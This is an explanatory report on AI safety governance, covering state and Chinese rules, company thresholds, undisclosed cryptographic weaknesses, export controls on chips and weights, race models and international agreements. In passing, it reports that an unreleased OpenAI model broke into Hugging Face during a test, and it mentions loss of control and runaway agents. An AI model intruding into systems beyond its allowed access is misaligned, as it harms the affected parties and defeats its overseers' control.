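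State laws also have some effect outside their own states. Anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California law, and few developers would run one set of tests for Californians and another for everyone else. This wider effect is perhaps the best argument in this area that partial rules are adequate, because most of the leading American laboratories are in California and one state's law therefore covers a large share of frontier AI development.

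Congress could override state laws on frontier AI safety. In June 2026, two members of the House released a 269-page draft that would have done so for three years and created federal reporting duties, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. But none of the three main federal proposals pending in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

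### China's rules for public services

China's main binding rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

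A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for providers to test. Most concern generated content that violates "core socialist values", discriminates, or infringes commercial or personal rights. It also covers unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024, revised in 2025) does discuss weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, but it is not binding.

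The Chinese list therefore covers risks that the American ones omit, and omits risks that they cover. A chatbot that criticises the government would fail China's assessment but pass every American test. The Chinese measures would not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal work, as OpenAI did with the more capable of the two that broke into Hugging Face, because the public cannot use it. They also would not clearly apply to a developer that only posts weights for download, although a company that built a public service on those weights would have to comply.

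### Company policies

The companies' safety policies list particular capabilities and the steps each company will take if a model reaches them. The lists overlap a good deal. The table compares the editions that four developers published in 2025, and later editions may differ.

| | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | AI that speeds up AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
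| **OpenAI** | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | Threshold | None |
| **Anthropic** | Threshold | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | None |
| **Google DeepMind** | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| **Meta** | Threshold | None | Threshold | None | None |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only hazard for which all four had a formal threshold. Anthropic had no threshold for cyber, the hazard over which the government withdrew the company's models a year later. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first policy but dropped it in 2025. AI that speeds up AI research appears in three of the policies but in neither the Accord's list nor California's, presumably because legislators have more trouble identifying whom it would hurt.

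Company policies can affect releases. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cyber threshold and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can apply such a limit in every country where it sells the model, which no single government can do.

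But a policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

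### A worked case: weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Many of the problems used today involve elliptic curves, a kind of equation. Engineers are already replacing encryption based on these curves with "post-quantum" methods, which use other problems and should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

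In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks its researchers found with Claude. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

The company was more cautious with a later result on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that it shared the work privately with several cryptographers in November before publishing it on the 30th. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, concluded that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks. In both episodes, specialists anywhere could check the findings themselves.

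They can't do so with a third set of findings, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly on 5 December. The companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

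The NSA had already asked the two companies to limit this kind of research to small, tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and the news agency AFP interpreted it as confirming that the tests continue, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept measuring what their models can do.

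On 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" and told the operators of national security systems to upgrade, while the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both phrases appear in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements are compatible, but a bank in Lagos or a ministry in Lisbon would want to know what period "immediate" covers.

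Foreign governments had to judge that for themselves, apparently with different amounts of information. The technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, which suggests somebody had briefed his agency in detail. Germany's cybersecurity agency worked from "information currently available" and could not rule out that existing methods would fail in the foreseeable future, according to Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. EU states complained that the United States was not giving them full information, according to a Politico report that Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU* summarises in Serbian. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms.

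The organisations that know most about the weaknesses plan to upgrade their systems soonest, which suggests that this uneven knowledge may be delaying the others. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The EU's target for critical infrastructure is the end of 2030. Britain is keeping its targets of 2031 for priority systems and 2035 for the rest, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. Part of the difference would exist even if knowledge were shared equally, because a company can change its software faster than a country can.

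None of the rules for advanced models determines who should have told whom about the weaknesses. The companies' testing did find them before release. The Accord covers cyber capabilities during training but gives foreign governments no role. SB 53 requires reports of incidents, and a mathematical discovery that nobody has misused isn't one. The EU's obligations apply mainly to models on the EU market, and these models were unreleased. The clearinghouse under the June order handles software flaws, which a vendor can patch, but no vendor is responsible for this one, which affects everyone who uses the mathematics. The NSA became the responsible body by default, and its job also includes reading other countries' messages. No report suggests that it is exploiting the weaknesses, but foreign officials can hardly ignore the possibility.

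There is a good case for the American approach. If the Americans had shared the methods with every government, attackers would soon have had them too. Other countries also didn't need the methods to protect themselves, because the post-quantum standards are free for anyone to adopt and the NSA's warning was public. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). On this view, a single national agency that acted early did most of the good an international body could have done.

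That defence works best for those who can upgrade without knowing the details, and less well for those who must choose between an expensive emergency change and a planned one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to base such decisions on "whisper networks". Telling allied cyber agencies the severity and likely timing, but not the method, would have helped the Germans without giving anyone the means to attack. Britain's experience suggests that the Americans may already do this for some allies.

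The Block reports that the NSA is now considering stricter rules. These would require security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, give the agency a first look at any significant result, and limit what commercial models can do in this area. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. The companies made a similar point in their statement, although they have an obvious interest in continuing the work. If a laboratory in another country finds the same weaknesses, the NSA will have no right to a first look, and that country's government may decide not to warn anyone.

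## Export controls and the limits of acting alone

The NSA's lack of power over foreign laboratories illustrates a general argument against national rules. A rule lowers risk only where it applies, but a dangerous capability that a company releases in one country can reach all the others. How much a government can achieve alone depends on how many countries could release such a capability and how they react to each other's rules.

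### A simple model of release

Suppose that each country i has a chance pᵢ of releasing a dangerous capability over some period, for example because a company there publishes the weights of a model that can plan attacks. If the countries' chances are independent, the chance that none of them releases it is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) and so on through the list. The chance of at least one release is therefore:

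1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The table applies this formula to two imaginary worlds. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

| World | What governments do | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| Ten countries at 2% each | Nothing | 18.3% |
| Ten countries at 2% each | Three cut their risk to 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Ten countries at 2% each | All ten cut their risk to 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Two leaders at 5%, eight others at 0.1% | Nothing | 10.5% |
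| Two leaders at 5%, eight others at 0.1% | The two leaders cut their risk to 0.5% | 1.8% |

In the first scenario, three governments cut their own risk by 90%, but the total falls by only about a quarter because the other seven countries change nothing. In the second, two governments remove most of the total risk, so it would make little difference if the other eight never passed a law.

How much one government can achieve alone depends on how concentrated the capability is. The ability to train frontier models is fairly concentrated, since most of the companies that can do it are in the United States and China. The ability to alter a published model is much more widespread, because anyone with modest hardware can strip out the safeguards, as Guerra's team at RAND did. So the same government may be able to do a great deal about new frontier models and very little about the open-weight models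 already in circulation.

### What independence leaves out

The formula assumes that countries act independently, which may not hold if they respond to a common cause. Suppose a single published discovery would lead all ten countries in the first world to release the capability together. The chance of at least one release would then be 2% instead of 18.3%, but three cautious countries would not lower it at all.

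Developers may also move to avoid new rules. Suppose the two leaders in the second world cut their risk to 0.5% each, and one of the other eight attracts the companies that leave, so that its risk rises from 0.1% to 3%. The total is then 4.6%, which is well above the 1.8% without relocation but less than half of the original 10.5%. Relocation therefore weakens the case for acting alone but does not defeat it. Moving is also hard, because a frontier developer needs enormous data centres and its home government may not let it leave. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese officials still reviewed the sale and the companies had to reverse it.

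Races are the more serious problem. If only one of the two leading countries cuts its risk to 0.5% and the other stays at 5%, the total falls from 10.5% to 6.2%. But if the other country speeds up to take advantage and lets its own risk rise to 9%, the total is 10.2%, and the first country has slowed its companies down with almost no reduction in total risk.

Politicians often use this possibility to argue against having any rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. He points out that this assumes three things: a lead gained by deregulating will last, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

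Abiri's evidence is strongest on the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri attributes the narrowing, which occurred even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure, to falling costs, open publication and the movement of researchers between employers and countries. Votes for pleasant answers are a rough measure of dangerous abilities, and the figures are nearly two years old, but the gap does not seem to have reopened. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing it during summer 2026.

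Abiri is less convincing on the second point. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and a carmaker that had years to meet an emissions standard is not much like a laboratory that has to hold back a finished model for 30 days. Only some rules will cause delays. On the third point, he concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive advantages. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage within months of arriving could therefore accept all of Abiri's data and still want to race.

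Rivals' ability to catch up quickly also weakens the case for restraint by one country. If rivals match a capability within months, a rule that keeps it off the market at home delays its spread by roughly that long, unless the rivals hold it back too.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when two countries would race and when they might not. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The quantities are:

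- A, the benefit to the country that gets AGI first;
- B, the benefit to the other country;
- x, the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half;
- c, the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates, for example through an uncontrolled system or a new weapon.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title. If the gain is smaller than c, mutual caution is stable because neither country would gain by accelerating alone.

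As an invented example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Two cautious countries can expect 70 each. If c is 8, a country that accelerates alone can expect 74, so both accelerate and can then expect 62 each. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 62, so both have reason to stay cautious.

Even then, a race remains possible. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will lose 20 anyway, so its own choice affects only who comes first. It can expect 50 if it joins the race and 38 if it doesn't. A greater shared danger therefore does not end a race unless each side also believes that the other will hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly. A domestic safety law might help a little if it is public and the government visibly enforces it, since it gives the rival some evidence of restraint.

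In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the baseline pace brings large benefits in the meantime. A country that cheats can lose many rounds of those benefits, but only if its rival notices the cheating and retaliates by accelerating permanently.

The model leaves a lot out, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that the two countries are identical and agree about the risks, and that the danger is no greater when both accelerate than when one does. It also takes the advantage of being first as given. If Abiri is right that followers catch up within months, A − B may be fairly small, which would make cooperation easier than talk of a race suggests. A later RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that cumulative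 shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### How an export control works

A domestic rule changes only a country's own pᵢ. An export control tries to change somebody else's, by keeping the means of building a dangerous system out of foreign hands. It doesn't need the other country's consent, which makes it attractive to a government that has given up on agreement. The process has four steps:

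1. The government puts an item on a list, with a technical description. For AI chips, the American description depends largely on how much computing a chip can do.
2. A company that wants to send a listed item to a controlled destination applies for a licence. Officials may judge each case on its merits or start from a presumption that they will refuse.
3. The exporter finds out who will use the item and for what purpose. If the buyer won't explain, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping.
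4. The government investigates violations, punishes them, and may put offenders on a list of buyers who need a licence for almost anything.

Exported chips are difficult to control because they can change hands after the sale. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* compares selling chips with renting out computing power. The seller of a physical chip controls only the first sale, whereas a cloud provider keeps the chip and can restrict who uses it and from where, if it checks its customers properly. Rented computing is therefore easier to supervise than exported hardware, at least in principle, although for several years American rules subjected it to less supervision.

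### Consensus and exemptions in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is meant to spare governments from controlling exports alone. Its member states agree on common lists of items that need an export licence. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new entry for AI. Russia is a member, which probably makes it harder to add a technology with great military value, although the states still amend the lists. Even when they agree on an entry, each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

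Its exemptions also matter more for AI than for most goods. The general note on software exempts software in the public domain, which probably includes published weights. It also exempts most generally available programs, meaning those that anyone can buy from stock without restriction and install without much help from the supplier. A company that keeps its weights and lets foreigners use the model over the internet arguably exports no software, because the model never leaves its servers. An entry for model weights would then apply mainly to private transfers, such as sending a closed model to a foreign subsidiary or customer. Those transfers matter, but requiring a licence for them would not stop spies from stealing the weights.

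### American controls on chips and rented computing

The US chip controls go well beyond the Wassenaar lists. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has been expanding them since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for civil and military frontier models.

The first version of the controls had technical weaknesses. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that the rules did not fully account for how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. The rules also relied on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made processor was well past the level of miniaturisation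 at which the controls were meant to stop Chinese factories.

The rules were also weak on chips held outside China. From October 2023 they forbade sending the chips to a third country for an entity headquartered in China, but they didn't expressly mention renting, so it appeared that Chinese developers could lawfully rent time abroad on chips they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose to the top ranks of chip importers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China.

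The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

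The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre that later starts to provide such access needs American permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already provided it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. Separately, advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files monthly reports.

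The threshold restricts frontier training. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to carry out the 10²⁶ operations that California's SB 53 uses to identify frontier models. But 750 chips are more than enough to run an existing model or retrain it for a narrow purpose. A company could also rent smaller amounts from several data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together only if they are linked. Unlinked data centres are of little use for one large training run, but they could run many separate copies of a finished model.

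BIS's authority to restrict remote access to advanced chips is legally uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from another law firm, WilmerHale, adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to give it this power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, also treats the bill as necessary to secure BIS's authority. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that the House had passed a revised one over objections from industry and foreign governments. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had forbidden such renting all along, but companies have built data centres on the opposite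 understanding.

The November rule also removed the only general American control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to any destination. Applications faced a presumption of refusal for all but 18 friendly destinations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control. When it wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to send the company a letter.

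### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding an entry for model weights to its catalogue of restricted and prohibited technology exports, a month before the United States deleted its own entry. The draft would add 40 technologies in total, 23 of them related to AI. Comments closed on 15 November.

The entry for large models would require a licence to export weights, source code and other core technology if the model passes any of three tests, according to ChinaTalk:

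- at least 10²⁶ training operations, the same number as in the abandoned American rule;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times reports that the entry also requires the developer to have trained the model on "important data" whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This condition would narrow the entry considerably.

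The three tests would cover different models, and none measures what harm a model could do. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest was at about a fifth of that, but four had more than two trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of the network for each task, so counting operations understates their capability. Counting parameters avoids that problem, but a developer can stay just below two trillion. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't name one.

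Other entries in the catalogue do name dangerous abilities. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would prohibit the export of AI systems that generate malicious code and change it to escape detection, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. The catalogue falls under China's trade law, not its separate regime for dual-use items, so a reader who searched only for "dual-use" would miss what may become the country's main export control on AI.

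The draft contains large exemptions. It leaves out technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the Chinese commerce ministry expects will allow export almost as soon as a company reports it. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as exporting it, but letting foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not.

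Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the government settles the final version. The first cases suggest that registration is a formality for open models. According to a Chinese state media account relayed by the technology site IT之家 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*), the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, within a week of the announcement, and had then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The government does at least learn from registration what is about to leave the country, whereas the American rules don't provide this information for open weights.

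### What still gets through

The figures on rented computing are patchy. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl and not a strong source, reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre and that Tencent secured 15,000 through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. If the numbers are even roughly right, both deals are far above the new threshold, and the second is large enough to matter for frontier training. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so nobody yet knows how many such arrangements will get a licence, end, or continue under an owner based elsewhere.

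Smuggling is harder to count because everyone involved hides it. The US government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in the five newly controlled countries, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures could expose chips that were recorded as imports but never used any electricity. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while renting was apparently lawful. If the new rule works, some of the demand may go back to smugglers.

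The controls have probably had some effect. ChinaTalk describes Chinese laboratories as short of computing power compared with American ones, and their largest training runs are consistent with that. But the shortage has not kept them far behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, using chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. Abiri treats this as evidence that controls push developers towards efficiency. That may be so, but DeepSeek might have gone further with better chips. The widely quoted training cost of $6 million also excludes most of what it took to develop the model.

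Most of China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights, so people in other countries can use them. American export controls do not apply when someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model. If the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, as Abiri's figures suggest, then keeping a dangerous capability inside an American company delays its spread by about that long.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses an economic framework to model how controls can weaken even if nobody changes them. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and monitoring them all may become more than the authorities can sustain. Export controls and cloud rules delay this by raising the cost, mostly deterring actors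 who were only just willing to pay. Sytsma recommends using the delay to work on defences and on the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after AI models become common. The framework includes no estimate of how long the delay would last, which governments would want to know for dual-use AI.

Export controls would hardly have affected the plot in the hypothetical case. The company in country A published its weights, so the American list would not have covered them even before November, and the Chinese procedure would probably have given the company an automatic licence. The group in country C needed only a download and a few chips, not a data centre. Under Sytsma's advice, the authorities would focus on the chemicals.

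### Security aims and commercial rivalry

Both governments justify their controls on security grounds. BIS refers to technologies that others could exploit to threaten the United States. China's commerce ministry warns that terrorists or other malicious groups might obtain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, and says its list isn't aimed at any particular country.

Parts of both the US and Chinese systems are hard to explain that way. In January 2026 the United States reopened a route for selling Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China while Congress was discussing how to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the signals mixed. The November rule exempts computing that runs commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.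 China's draft includes solar cells alongside AI, and one of its tests for a leading model is how many people use it. ChinaTalk classifies several of the AI entries, including those on frontier models and chip design, as intellectual property protection. A licence requirement for selling a company to foreigners, like the one that would now apply to Manus, keeps valuable technology at home whether or not it is dangerous.

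The draft's timing adds to the suspicion. It came out during a fragile trade truce, after the two countries had agreed in September to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that an American response was only a matter of time (*China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, 2026).

The treatment of open weights is perhaps the strongest evidence that governments are not concerned only with misuse. A government that was would treat the publication of a powerful new model as the most serious kind of export, because it reaches every country at once and nobody can undo it. Yet the United States has no export control on open release, and China proposes to approve it automatically. Both have good reasons to allow it, since open models help researchers, small companies and poorer countries. But open release has also won Chinese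 developers customers and trust around the world, and Beijing would give up that commercial advantage by restricting it.

A control adopted for mixed motives can still be useful. A government that gains commercially from a rule has a lasting reason to enforce it, and American chip controls have far more force than anything the Wassenaar states could agree on for AI. But such a rule changes with the rivalry. Officials may relax it in a trade deal even though the danger hasn't changed, as could happen with chips, or tighten it in ways that make the other side hurry. In the terms of RAND's model, a country that believes its rival is using controls to win the race is unlikely to see them as a sign of restraint.

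## Existing agreements between states on AI risk

Since 2023, states have made several agreements about AI risk, the newest of which they announced in autumn 2026. The agreements cover joint testing of models, scientific assessment, political commitments and warnings about incidents. None of the agreements described below is a binding treaty.

### Shared testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It grew out of a statement of intent from the May 2024 Seoul summit. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories said they would make their testing methods more compatible, share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and, where appropriate, create evaluations together. Nine countries, including the United States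 but not China, launched the network with the EU in November 2024.

Compatible methods matter because two institutes can test the same model and get different results. One may give the model more attempts, better tools or a more skilful prompt, and find a dangerous ability the other misses. In 2025 members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cyberattack, largely to learn how to run such tests.

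The network can't make a developer hand over a model or make a government act on a bad result. For both, each institute depends on its own country's laws and its arrangements with companies.

### Scientific assessment at the UN

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. They review existing research and report once a year, but don't prescribe policy or test models. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue between governments cover only non-military AI.

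The Dialogue first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. One proposal under discussion was for countries in a region to share AI chips.

An early issue paper from the panel covers the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This may matter for misuse as well as fairness, because a model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language that is less common in its training data. The testing network could check the finding, but nobody is required to do so.

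### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in person and by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text, with a list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

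The agreement has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The evaluations are to focus on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

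In the second part, on responsibility, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to being able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which would cover the OpenAI test that ended in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale damage crosses borders.

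The third part, on warnings, is worded more softly. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The first part names chemical and biological dangers, but the third could include them only under a general phrase about other warning signs of serious harm. A laboratory that discovered a customer using its model to plan a nerve-agent attack could reasonably read that phrase as covering its case, but the text doesn't make this explicit.

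The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents, but he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. Macron later suggested that governments could give the Call force by making acceptance of its principles a condition of access to markets. No government has adopted that condition.

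The number of signatories grew quickly:

| Source of the count | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| First reports, 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| Dutch government's list, 10 November | 9 | 9 |
| UN technology envoy, shortly before 23 November | 17 | 10 |
| Macron, 23 November | 18 | 11 |

The first row comes from BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the third from HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* and the last from dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The countries on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

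US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to the French communiqué as reported by ABC Color, but the United States did not sign the Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the Call includes some of the most important American developers but not their government. No Chinese developer is on the Dutch list.

The Call also builds on an appeal by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. In November, Gill, the UN envoy, counted 32 states and the European Commission as supporters of that appeal. The appeal seems to be the statement that 20 countries issued at the UN in September, which urged members to explore creating an international institution for AI. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to *Canada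 joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting between the two countries in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. But that November, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

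Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of a new US-China dialogue on AI on 20 September. The Chinese side's account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and described them as part of trade consultations. Bessent was more specific about the hazards, naming runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

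After President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for calming serious incidents. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the announcement gave no opening date for the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the two governments still hadn't disclosed who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

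Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump announced afterward that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that such rules would help China win.

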